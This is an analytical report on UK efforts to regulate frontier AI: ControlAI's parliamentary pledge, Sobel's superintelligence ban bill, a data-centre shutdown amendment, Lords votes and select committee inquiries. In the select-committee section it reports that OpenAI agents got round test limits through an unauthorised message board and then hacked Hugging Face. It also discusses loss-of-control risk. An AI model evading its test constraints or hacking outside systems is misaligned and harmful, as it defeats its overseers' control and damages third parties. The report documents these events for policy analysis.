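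The signatories don't all want the same thing. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Baroness Berger, who speaks for the campaign, said that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, but the statement mentions only regulation, so signing it did not commit the 125 signatories to supporting a ban.

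The number of UK lawmakers backing the call for regulations on advanced AI passed 100 with no visible effect on ministers. The technology department's response, reported in The Epoch Times' *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, repeated Baroness Lloyd's statement to the Lords a month earlier that existing rules already cover AI.

### How ControlAI compares with eight other campaigns

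In May 2026, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns. Their ties to ControlAI matter here too, because they took its figures from its impact report, website and conversations with its staff. They estimated some of the other campaigns' staffing numbers.

| Campaign | What it wanted | Who signed up | Time | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
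| ControlAI | Binding rules on the most powerful AI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | One-to-one briefings |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 192 MPs, 54 peers | 5.5 years | Pressure from constituents |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | Public pressure and local referendums |
| The Big Ask | A climate change law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Mass letter-writing and a coalition |
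| Conservative Environment Network | Conservative support for environmental principles | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | Building a network of MPs |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Opposition to net zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | Open letters by Conservative MPs |
| Results UK | Support for international development | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | Running parliamentary groups and events |
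| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Commitments to Palestinian rights | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | Online form |
| Greenpeace | Votes for climate policies | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Knocking on doors |

According to the paper, ControlAI gained about 94 signatories a year, or 31 for each person working on Parliament. The People's Pledge gained 87 a year and Zero Hour about 45.

The eight campaigns were chosen for variety from among those that were well known and fairly successful. This probably makes ControlAI's speed look less unusual than it would in a sample that included forgotten failures. But several of the comparisons are not very informative. Greenpeace signed up voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up councillors. Both groups are much larger than the number of MPs, and neither is under a Commons whip. Results UK counts members of all-party groups, which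 MPs and peers can join with almost no effort. Zero Hour, the People's Pledge and the Big Ask are the most useful comparisons, since all three asked MPs to support a particular law or a referendum.

ControlAI ranks high among these campaigns only if peers and members of the devolved legislatures are counted. Its *Campaign Statement* lists 44 MPs, excluding one duplicate, or about 33 a year. Zero Hour recruited about 35 MPs a year with one or two people working on Parliament, and the People's Pledge recruited 87. The Big Ask was far ahead, with 412 MPs signing an early day motion, a formal way for MPs to register an opinion. These motions lapse at the end of a parliamentary session, so the signatures must have come within about 18 months, or roughly 275 a year.

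ControlAI did have the least familiar subject. Parliament had already passed the Climate Change Act and adopted a net zero target before Zero Hour began, whereas few politicians had heard of superintelligence in 2024. This is the strongest point in the comparison, but the claim that ControlAI began with none of the other campaigns' advantages, such as public support or famous early backers, goes too far. ControlAI could open every meeting with a warning signed by Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI, 87% of people in the UK wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them. It also had funding from people such as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, whom City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names among its backers.

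### What the Big Ask had besides signatures

How quickly a campaign recruits MPs is a poor guide to whether it gets its law. Since 2020, 192 MPs have backed Zero Hour's Climate and Nature Bill, equivalent to almost 30% of the seats in the Commons, but the bill hasn't passed. It came up for a second reading in January 2025 as a private member's bill. Ministers didn't support it, and MPs voted to adjourn the debate, which left it with no realistic way forward.

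Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, launched the Big Ask campaign in May 2005. Eighteen months later the government announced a climate change bill in the Queen's Speech, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. The 412 MPs who signed the campaign's early day motion made up 64% of the House, so ministers could be confident that a bill would pass. But signing an early day motion commits an MP to very little, and the campaign had many other advantages.

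About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask climate campaign, or roughly 310 per constituency. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent a little over 10,000 emails by May 2026, about 15 per constituency. More than 100 organisations joined the Big Ask's coalition, and Friends of the Earth had well over 100 staff. Most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem, though no country had yet passed the kind of law the campaign wanted.

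The parties were also competing over the issue. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader in December 2005, was courting voters who cared about the environment, and in September 2006 he joined Friends of the Earth in calling for a bill. If the Labour government had refused, he could easily have attacked it. The Stern Review, a report for the Treasury on the economics of climate change, came out a few weeks before the Queen's Speech and made it easier for ministers to defend the cost. The signatures probably helped, but nobody can say whether they would have been enough without the letters, the coalition and Cameron.

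lgonza and the co-author accept part of this. They note that the campaigns that changed the law or the constitution also built wide public support, and don't claim that briefings are the best method overall.

### When a count moves ministers

The welfare rebellion of 2025 is the clearest recent case of a list of signatures changing government policy. That June, more than 120 Labour MPs signed an amendment that would have stopped the welfare bill at its second reading. Labour had a working majority of 165, so 83 rebels, just over half that number, could have defeated the government if every other party had joined them. The amendment had about 40 more signatories than needed.

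Ministers first promised to protect existing recipients of the disability benefit they planned to restrict. During the debate on 1 July, they dropped the restriction from the bill. The 49 Labour MPs who still voted against the bill were 34 short of the number needed to defeat it. Most of the MPs who had signed were therefore willing to return to the government side once they had won the kind of concessions such a threat is meant to secure.

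ControlAI is far from that position. Its 44 signatories in the Commons are just under 7% of MPs, and only about 25 of them are Labour. On the party numbers of August 2026, if all 25 joined every opposition MP in voting for a tougher AI law, the government would still win by 378 votes to 261. The campaign would need 84 Labour rebels to win, more than three times the number of Labour MPs who had signed by May.

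Signing the statement is also a much smaller step than defying a whip. The welfare amendment was due for a vote within days, so signing it showed the whips how an MP intended to vote. A Labour MP can sign ControlAI's statement, which asks the government to keep a promise in its own manifesto, without breaking with the party, whereas voting against the government would put the MP's career at risk. lgonza considers ControlAI's request demanding because signatories publicly call for specific and somewhat controversial regulation of a technically complex subject. Signing may be awkward with colleagues who disagree, but party managers are unlikely to punish it.

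Some of ControlAI's Labour supporters have rebelled before. John McDonnell was among the seven MPs Labour suspended in 2024, and Neil Duncan-Jordan, Brian Leishman and Rachael Maskell were among the four it suspended a year later. They would be more likely than most to carry out a threat to rebel. But the whips already expect trouble from them, so ministers would learn less from their support than from that of 20 loyal backbenchers.

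Rebel MPs can change policy even when they lose a vote. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied the whip to vote for a referendum on EU membership. The motion was heavily defeated because the Labour leadership opposed it too, but Cameron promised a referendum 15 months later. He also feared losing voters to the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the EU. The People's Pledge had helped to organise MPs on a question that already divided the Conservatives and could cost them seats. AI safety had not become that kind of question for Labour by late 2026, so a defeated rebellion over it would probably have been easier to ignore.

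### A letter to Google DeepMind

MPs can also press a company directly, and party whips don't prevent them. In 2025 PauseAI UK's volunteers emailed their MPs asking them to sign a letter to Sir Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's London AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published on 29 August, has the names of 63 parliamentarians.

The signatories accused Google DeepMind of breaking commitments Google had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google had promised to be open about how it tested its models and any part governments played. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, it published no safety evaluation. A month later it published a short document with little about outside testing, and it would not tell journalists whether AISI had been involved. The signatories wanted DeepMind to treat a model as deployed once the public could use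 it, even if the company called it "experimental". They also asked for a timetable for future safety reports and the names of the outside testers for each model.

They got part of an answer when DeepMind told TIME, which had the letter before publication, that it had given AISI the model only after releasing it. That was more than the company had previously disclosed, but it concerned one model and did not commit the company to anything for later models. Other developers, including Meta and xAI, had published less about their testing. DeepMind was still a sensible target because it was the only leading developer headquartered in Britain and had a reputation for safety to protect.

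Only 14 of the 63 signatories were MPs, and 11 of those 14 also appear on ControlAI's list. Adding the two groups' totals would therefore overstate support for AI safety in the Commons.

### The September 2026 letter to Burnham

More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham on 11 September 2026, in a letter that ControlAI published. According to Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, they asked him to support Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service. They came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others.

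The letter was a better test of support for a ban than the campaign statement, because its signatories backed a particular bill. It had fewer signatories than the 93 at Westminster who had signed the statement by May, but some of them, such as the broadcaster Baroness Benjamin, had not signed the statement by then. The government declined to support the bill.

Eleven weeks later Burnham moved closer to the second request. On 30 November he told the Commons Liaison Committee, made up mainly of select committee chairs, that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He said he would put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda and seek a compact on human control, transparency, independent checks and misuse. Such a compact would fall well short of a ban. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

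Burnham had more immediate reasons to act than the MPs' letter. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reports that he had spoken two days earlier to Hassabis and to Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. AISI's leaders had written to him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Attackers who appeared to have used AI tools had also recently broken into systems at the Department for Work and Pensions. The MPs may have helped to put the G20 on his list of options, but the warnings from his own experts and the attack on the department seem more likely to have changed his mind.

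### Extinction and the harms already happening

Some people who want stricter AI laws think that campaigns about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI already does. In October 2023 more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, wrote to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, objecting that his coming AI safety summit concentrated on remote risks and left out workers and communities whom AI was already affecting. The evidence for the remote risks is also less certain. The House of Lords Library notes that experts have identified theoretical ways people could lose control of AI, but that nobody knows how likely this is.

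Other campaigners are competing for the same ministers' time. In its *Letter to PM Burnham* (2026), published in July, the free-expression group Article 19 urged him to curb the market power of large technology companies. In February MPs called for strong AI regulation after people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images. In their statement, which appears in TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2026), they pointed out that nobody outside government knew whether AISI had assessed this risk or had the information to do so.

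ControlAI replies that the two concerns support each other. García Martínez says that sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to doubt whether existing law was adequate and to want to know more about AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested public attitudes in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

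The public can worry about several AI risks at once, but the government has limited time for legislation. If ministers had only one slot for an AI bill, a law on testing frontier models could displace one on deepfakes or AI at work. A single bill could cover some of both, since a duty to give AISI information before release would have helped with Grok as well as with more dangerous models. So far, the extinction campaign hasn't taken legislative time from other AI issues. The AI safety powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 mainly target illegal AI-generated content, not frontier developers.

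## Backbench bills, amendments and the House of Lords

MPs and peers can sign pledges and letters to ask others to act, but they can also propose legislation themselves, either by introducing their own bills or by tabling amendments to government bills. In 2026 ControlAI helped members do both.

### Thirteen Fridays

The ballot gives backbenchers their best chance with a private member's bill. Early in each session, MPs enter a draw, and the 20 winners get first claim on the time available. Under the ten minute rule, an MP speaks for up to ten minutes in favour of a new law, one opponent can reply for the same length of time, and the House decides whether the bill can be introduced. An MP can also present a bill without a speech.

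The Commons normally sets aside 13 Fridays a session for all these bills, from 9.30am to 2.30pm, which gives about 65 hours for well over a hundred bills. On the first seven Fridays, bills awaiting their second reading come first, and the top seven MPs in the ballot can each take the opening slot on one of them. After that, the bills that have got furthest take priority. According to Parallel Parliament, an unofficial website that tracks bills, ballot bills are often the only ones with a chance to progress.

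Opponents can stop a backbench bill without a majority. If they are still talking at 2.30pm, the debate ends without a vote and the bill goes to the back of the queue for another Friday. Supporters can force a vote before then, but at least 100 MPs must vote to end the debate, and most MPs spend Fridays in their constituencies. At 2.30pm a clerk reads out the titles of the bills the House hasn't reached. Each gets its second reading without debate unless an MP shouts "Object", which government whips often do. On 4 July 2025, MPs blocked one bill after another in this way, including one on the safety of multi-storey car parks (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A bill with the same title was waiting for a second reading in November 2026.

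House of Commons Library figures show that seven private members' bills became law in the 2019–21 session and 24 in 2022–23, an unusually high number. Most bills that pass have government support, and departments sometimes write a bill and offer it to an MP who did well in the ballot. Presentation bills, which MPs introduce without a speech, do much worse. In spring 2026, Parallel Parliament's *Presentation Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament* listed 136 in their initial stages and one that had reached committee after second reading. The Commons last refused a government bill a second reading in 1986.

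A blocked bill can still lead to a law. In June 2018 the Conservative MP Sir Christopher Chope objected to a backbench bill against upskirting, taking photographs under someone's clothes without their consent. After a public outcry, ministers introduced their own bill, which became law the next year. But ministers had also supported the backbench bill, so the objection only delayed the law.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

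Alex Sobel introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Bill under the ten minute rule on 8 September 2026, according to UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026). ControlAI had written the bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The group had been looking for a sponsor, and on the page about its British work it still invites parliamentarians who would like to "table our bill" to get in touch.

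ControlAI's full draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, gives the most detailed picture of what a British ban could look like. Sobel's bill has a slightly shorter title, but its stated purpose, which Stan quotes, matches the draft almost word for word.

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security by displacing, getting around or disabling the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who tried to develop such a system, or recklessly risked developing one, could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also confiscate the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and normally have them destroyed.

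Nobody can easily tell in advance whether a system will reach that level, so the draft also restricts what it calls precursors:

- Computing power. Ministers could require large suppliers to keep a register of their customers and what they use the computing power for.
- Dangerous skills, including hacking, manipulating people and acquiring money without meaningful human control. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering their training data.
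- Automated AI research. Pursuing it would be an offence in itself, with the same penalties as developing superintelligence.

The ban on automated research would probably be the first part of the draft to affect companies. Lord Watson, a Labour peer who supports ControlAI's campaign, told the Lords in June that companies were already investing in AI that develops more AI. A company could break the ban without intending to build superintelligence. It could comply by having a person approve the AI's objectives and methods before each important stage. Whether this would slow companies down depends on how carefully that person reviewed them.

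The rules on skills would also cover work that many people want companies to do. Making a model better at finding security flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, but the draft presumes that a developer who materially improves a model's hacking ability has taken a substantial risk. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk or carried on when a reasonable person would have stopped.

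The main weakness is that the offences cover only activities carried out in the UK, so the ban would apply to Google DeepMind's researchers in London but not to a company that did all its work in California. To address this, the draft would require the home secretary to seek an international ban and to hold ministerial meetings on the subject at least twice a year. The draft also contains some errors. For example, it sets a penalty for an offence under section 13(7), but that subsection doesn't contain one. Government lawyers could have corrected such errors if ministers had adopted the bill.

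Ministers opposed Sobel's bill from the start. On the day of his speech, Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that they were still exploring narrower measures against national security risks. MPs often introduce bills like this to draw attention to an issue, as MLex notes in *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). This one did attract attention, including the letter to Burnham from more than 70 MPs and peers.

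The bill's second reading was due on Friday 13 November, when UK Parliament listed it twelfth out of 28 bills. MPs rarely debate more than a few bills on a Friday, so Sobel's could realistically get a second reading only if nobody objected at 2.30pm. The government opposed the bill, so it almost certainly got neither a debate nor a second reading. Fifteen of the 28 bills were back on UK Parliament's list for 4 December, but Sobel's was not. He can name another Friday until the session ends, though the bill would face the same obstacles.

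### Lord Holmes's bill

Peers can introduce bills too, and the Lords rarely refuses one a second reading. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes introduced an AI bill on 22 November 2023, and it completed its Lords stages with a third reading on 10 May 2024, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*. It then needed time in the Commons, but Rishi Sunak called a general election 12 days later and the bill fell. Holmes introduced it again on 4 March 2025. Westminster Brief records nothing after the first reading.

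Holmes's bill was much broader and milder than Sobel's ban. It would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and required companies that use AI to appoint a responsible officer. It mainly covered the use of AI across the economy, so it would have done little about a dangerous model during training.

On 4 June 2026 Holmes used a question for short debate to ask ministers for their assessment of the case for a cross-sector AI bill. Peers debate such a question for about an hour in Grand Committee, away from the main chamber, and a minister replies, but there is no vote. Holmes had eight minutes to speak and most other speakers had about two.

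In the debate, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces, peers who want a law disagreed about which one. Lord Harper, a Conservative, favoured a short act that would give existing regulators a set of principles, and opposed a single AI regulator. Baroness Harding wanted a commission first, like the Warnock committee that examined human embryology in the 1980s. Lord Young of Acton argued against more regulation, which he thought would favour large companies that can afford compliance departments. Several others asked for rules on how developers build models as well as how people use them.

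Lord Tarassenko, who belongs to no party, wanted to make the AI Security Institute an independent body by law. He said a future government could otherwise repurpose it or close it overnight. He had written a bill to prevent this, but it wasn't drawn in the Lords ballot. The following month, Burnham moved the institute as part of his reorganisation, which didn't require Parliament's permission.

### An emergency power over data centres

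Amending a government bill avoids the shortage of parliamentary time, because ministers have already found time for it. But an amendment must stay close to the bill's subject. A general ban on superintelligence would not have fitted into the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services, though that bill also covers data centres, where AI systems run.

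Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025, and it had its second reading on 6 January 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. For the report stage, Alex Sobel worked with ControlAI on an amendment, new clause 12 (NC12). ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* has the text. The clause would have let ministers make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an AI emergency. Because it used the word "may", ministers could have chosen not to make the regulations.

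Eleven MPs backed the amendment, according to TechRound. It included a definition of superintelligence, which ControlAI said in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* it hoped would be the first in any law. Later laws could have borrowed the definition even if ministers had never used the amendment's powers.

The Commons debated the amendments on 16 June 2026 and voted on three of them. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that MPs rejected one, on reducing reliance on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77. New clause 12 (NC12) was not added to the bill either. By September a peer was asking for the kind of power NC12 proposed, and ministers were refusing it.

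The peer, Lord Clement-Jones, is a Liberal Democrat who supports ControlAI's campaign. He called the power a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could damage national infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government replied that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to BBC reporting cited in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a good argument against trying to keep a model out of the country, but it is less convincing when the system causing the emergency runs in a British data centre, where shutting it down could at least gain some time.

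The Lords considered the bill in Grand Committee, where peers can't hold a vote and a single objection defeats an amendment. Many therefore use this stage to make ministers explain themselves. In UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, for instance, Clement-Jones describes another of his amendments as "probing". It would have stopped ministers from using regulations to weaken Parliament's scrutiny of a code of practice under the bill. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, wanted the bill to cover even small data centres if an incident at one could seriously affect the country, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Peers who want a vote on a shutdown power have to wait for the Lords report stage.

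The bill was still in the Lords on 12 October, when Narayan told MPs how ministers might strengthen it. Besides the reporting of near misses, he mentioned reducing AI risks that spread across organisations and making sure that people learn from incidents. One of the risks he named was loss of control, which NC12's supporters had wanted ministers to take seriously. But the possible changes otherwise have little in common with NC12, because they would help the government find out what had gone wrong rather than give it a power to shut something down. Narayan also promised plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, but he didn't propose a legal power to order a shutdown. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified the lack of a power to stop dangerous systems as one of the gaps in British law.

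### Why ministers lose votes in the Lords

An amendment like NC12 has a better chance of winning a vote in the Lords than in the Commons. No party has had a majority in the Lords since 1999, when most hereditary peers lost their seats. Labour holds well under half the seats, and a large group of independent peers, the crossbenchers, has no whip. If the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats agree on an amendment and enough crossbenchers join them, the government loses the vote.

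The government can then use its majority in the Commons to remove the amendment, which starts the ping-pong between the Houses. If each House insists on its own position and neither offers an alternative, the bill dies. Members on both sides usually want to avoid that, so they keep rewording their proposals. Each new version gives ministers another chance to concede something and makes them defend their position again in public.

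### Five defeats over copyright

In 2025 peers tested how much they could win this way on AI. The Data (Use and Access) Bill was mostly about how organisations share and use data, but Kidron wanted it to protect writers, musicians and other artists whose work AI companies were using to train models without permission. Her proposal would have required companies to disclose which works they had used, so that the owners could enforce their rights or ask for payment.

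Peers defeated the government over this five times.

| Date in 2025 | Votes for Kidron's proposal | Votes against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 145 | 126 | 19 |
| 12 May | 272 | 125 | 147 |
| 19 May | 289 | 118 | 171 |
| 2 June | 242 | 116 | 126 |
| 4 June | 221 | 116 | 105 |

The number of peers voting with the government hardly changed. The government's margin of defeat grew in May because many more peers turned up to support Kidron, after a public campaign that included Sir Elton John and Sir Paul McCartney. The margin shrank in June as some of those peers stopped voting.

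MPs removed the proposal each time. In May they also claimed financial privilege, the Commons' right to the last word on public spending, because enforcing the new duty would have cost money. By convention peers don't insist on an amendment after such a claim, but they can propose another, so Kidron proposed one with new wording.

On 11 June the Lords let the bill through without a disclosure duty, after winning a promise of more work on the subject. The act required ministers to give Parliament a progress statement within six months. It also required them to publish an assessment of the economic effects of their options and a report on copyright and AI, both within nine months instead of the 12 they had first offered. None of these duties applied to AI companies. A year later, in the June 2026 debate, the Conservative peer Lord Black complained that ministers had kicked even basic transparency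 "into the long grass".

Peers had an unusually strong position in this dispute. The bill had started in the Lords, so the government could not have used the Parliament Acts to pass it without them, and they could have blocked it by holding out. But the bill contained measures that many of them wanted, including a new offence of creating sexually explicit deepfakes, and most peers accept that the elected House should prevail in the end. An amendment adding a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would start from a weaker position because that bill began in the Commons. It would also lack the support of the newspapers and famous musicians whose income was at stake in the earlier dispute.

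### Failed amendments that change the law

Counting votes may understate the influence of backbenchers and peers. The political scientists Meg Russell and Daniel Gover examined this in *Legislation at Westminster* (2017). They followed 12 government bills from 2005 to 2012, with more than 4,000 amendments, and interviewed over 100 people who had worked on the bills, including ministers, officials, parliamentarians and members of outside groups.

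Nearly all the amendments that ministers proposed passed, and nearly all the others failed. Russell and Gover then grouped amendments that made the same point at different stages and traced the origins of the ministers' versions. Many were technical corrections, but most of those that significantly changed policy responded to pressure from members who weren't ministers. A backbencher might withdraw an amendment after a minister promised to consider it, and some weeks later the minister would propose a similar one. The official count records the backbencher's amendment as a failure for Parliament and the minister's as a success for the government.

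Labour backbenchers, for example, wanted the Energy Act 2008 to include feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a price to households and small producers who generate renewable electricity. Their amendment failed in the Commons in the spring, but ministers added a power to create the tariffs when the bill was in the Lords that autumn.

Russell and Gover also found that members often don't expect their amendments to pass. They may want information, a minister's assurance on the record, or to show voters where they stand. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that members failed to get what they wanted.

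The method depends on judgment, because ministers may be responding to newspapers, companies or their own officials as well as to Parliament. It also misses some influence, such as when ministers leave something out of a bill because they expect opposition to it. The study covers only bills that ministers chose to introduce, so it offers little encouragement to a campaign for a law that ministers don't want.

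By this standard, NC12 had not succeeded by October 2026. Ministers were considering AI changes to the same bill four months after the amendment failed, which fits the pattern Russell and Gover describe. But the changes differed in substance from the amendment, and the summer's incidents with AI agents are a more obvious reason for them. If near-miss reporting ends up in the act, Sobel and Clement-Jones could reasonably claim to have kept ministers talking about AI emergencies while the bill was going through Parliament.

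## Select committees and official advice to ministers

Select committees cannot vote on bills, but they can make ministers and companies answer questions in public. Three of them pressed the government on AI in autumn 2026. On 30 November, Andy Burnham announced four principles for AI to a fourth committee, the day after his own experts sent him a warning. An advocacy group deciding where to spend its time would want to know whether the committees or the experts prompted his announcement.

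### How an inquiry puts pressure on ministers

A select committee chooses its own subjects, so ministers can't keep an issue off its agenda. It usually publishes a call for written evidence, which anyone can answer, and then chooses witnesses to question in public. Campaign groups can take part at either stage, and a written submission takes a small group far less work than briefing MPs one by one.

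Members question ministers and officials too. A minister who thinks existing law is adequate has to defend that view on the record, to MPs who may have just heard from people who disagree. The members then agree on a report, and the government normally has two months to reply. Ministers can't easily dismiss the report as an opposition attack, because committees include MPs from the governing party. For example, seven of the 11 members of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee are Labour MPs.

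Committees can require people in Britain to give evidence, but they have little power over anyone abroad. Mark Zuckerberg turned down several invitations from a Commons committee in 2018 and suffered no penalty. A committee also can't make ministers introduce a bill or even reply on time.

### From a hacking incident to an inquiry

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, about the incident. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough or whether ministers were considering legal requirements. She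 also asked how Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could take a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research.

Onwurah gave Narayan two weeks to answer. A chair can send a letter like this without holding an inquiry first, so it suits an issue that has just come up.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights took much longer, beginning its inquiry in July 2025 and publishing its report on 14 September 2026, after ten public hearings and more than 70 written submissions. Its witnesses included campaigners, academics, regulators and technology companies. The report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including a ban on systems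 that infer people's emotions. The committee also wanted the companies that develop AI to bear more responsibility, because they can often pass liability on to less powerful organisations that use it.

Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had introduced ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence only six days earlier. But the report is mainly about discrimination, privacy and how people can get redress. The committee's six MPs and six peers, who come from three parties and the crossbenches, had spent more than a year on those subjects. A sympathetic chair can help a campaign be heard, but would struggle to redirect a cross-party inquiry towards the campaign's cause.

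The government's reply was due by 14 November. Three days later ministers still hadn't published one.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, wrote to Narayan about AI regulation on 16 September and had a reply within a week. Narayan (2026) said that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" but did not commit them to any. He also confirmed that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, and enclosed an article he had written for the Times.

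Byrne's committee held its hearing on 13 October, with three panels. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first and explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Members then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before questioning AISI and senior government officials.

In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne says the companies were in disarray over what rules were needed, and that officials admitted the government hadn't decided how or when to act. Byrne wants new rules, so his account is not neutral. But campaigners can quote an admission that officials make at a public hearing, which makes it more useful to them than one a minister makes in a private meeting.

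The day before the hearing, Narayan gave a speech on AI safety and made a statement to MPs, and AISI published a paper on technical standards. The hearing may have sped up some of this, though Parliament had also just returned from its autumn break.

### "Guardrails for growth"

The committee published its report on 18 November, five weeks after the hearing. It found ten gaps in how Britain deals with frontier AI:

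1. No definition of which harms and risks are acceptable.
2. No legal power to get access to models.
3. No independent verification of companies' safety claims.
4. Too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release.
5. No requirement for evidence of safety before release.
6. No compulsory reporting of incidents.
7. No power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
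8. Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as putting a model's weights online.
9. Inadequate rules on liability and redress.
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers.

The committee called for a bill and for a regulator separate from AISI. It recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention on AI safety.

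The committee mainly argues that people and businesses will not adopt AI they don't trust, so safety rules would help the economy. This is a sensible way to approach ministers who worry about growth. The committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual British labour productivity growth. But those estimates measure the effect of AI itself, not how much of the gain depends on a safety law.

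No campaign group had its own panel on 13 October, and the committee chose to issue targeted calls for evidence over time instead of starting with a general one. Even so, several of the gaps match what campaigners had already asked for. Sobel's amendment had proposed a shutdown power, and PauseAI UK had pressed Google DeepMind about outside testing. The committee's concern about training and internal use partly covers the automated research that ControlAI's draft bill would have banned.

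The match is only weak evidence that these groups influenced the report. Many researchers with no connection to them also want incident reporting and independent testing, and the former employees probably had more influence on the section on whistleblowers. The committee also left out the groups' most ambitious demands. It did not list the lack of a ban on superintelligence as a gap or include a pause in development among its five approaches.

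The committee disagreed with ControlAI about which body should be the regulator. ControlAI had earlier proposed making AISI an independent regulator with the power to enforce safety standards, which would give legal powers to the people who already know the models best. A separate regulator would let AISI remain the companies' partner, but the new body would need staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that AISI has attracted top technical staff even though it pays less than private companies. A second public body would have to hire from the same small pool of technical staff.

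Alongside the report, the committee asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety. Groups that had not taken part in the October hearing could respond.

### AISI's letter and Burnham's four principles

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on Sunday 29 November. In the passages he later read out from their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), they said companies were using AI to build their next models, and there was evidence this was speeding up development. They did not know how far this would go, or whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, which they called recursive self-improvement. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee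 and control it. They also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The next day Burnham made his first appearance as prime minister before the Liaison Committee, with Byrne, Onwurah and Sobel present. He said at the start that he had "something significant to say about AI", according to the official transcript, *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). The first questions were about the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Byrne then asked how he would deal with AI systems advancing faster than people could keep them safe.

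Burnham read from the AISI letter and added a figure of his own. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He then set out four principles:

- Control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Transparency: developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
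- Independent verification: outside experts can check how developers manage the risks, possibly by working inside the labs.
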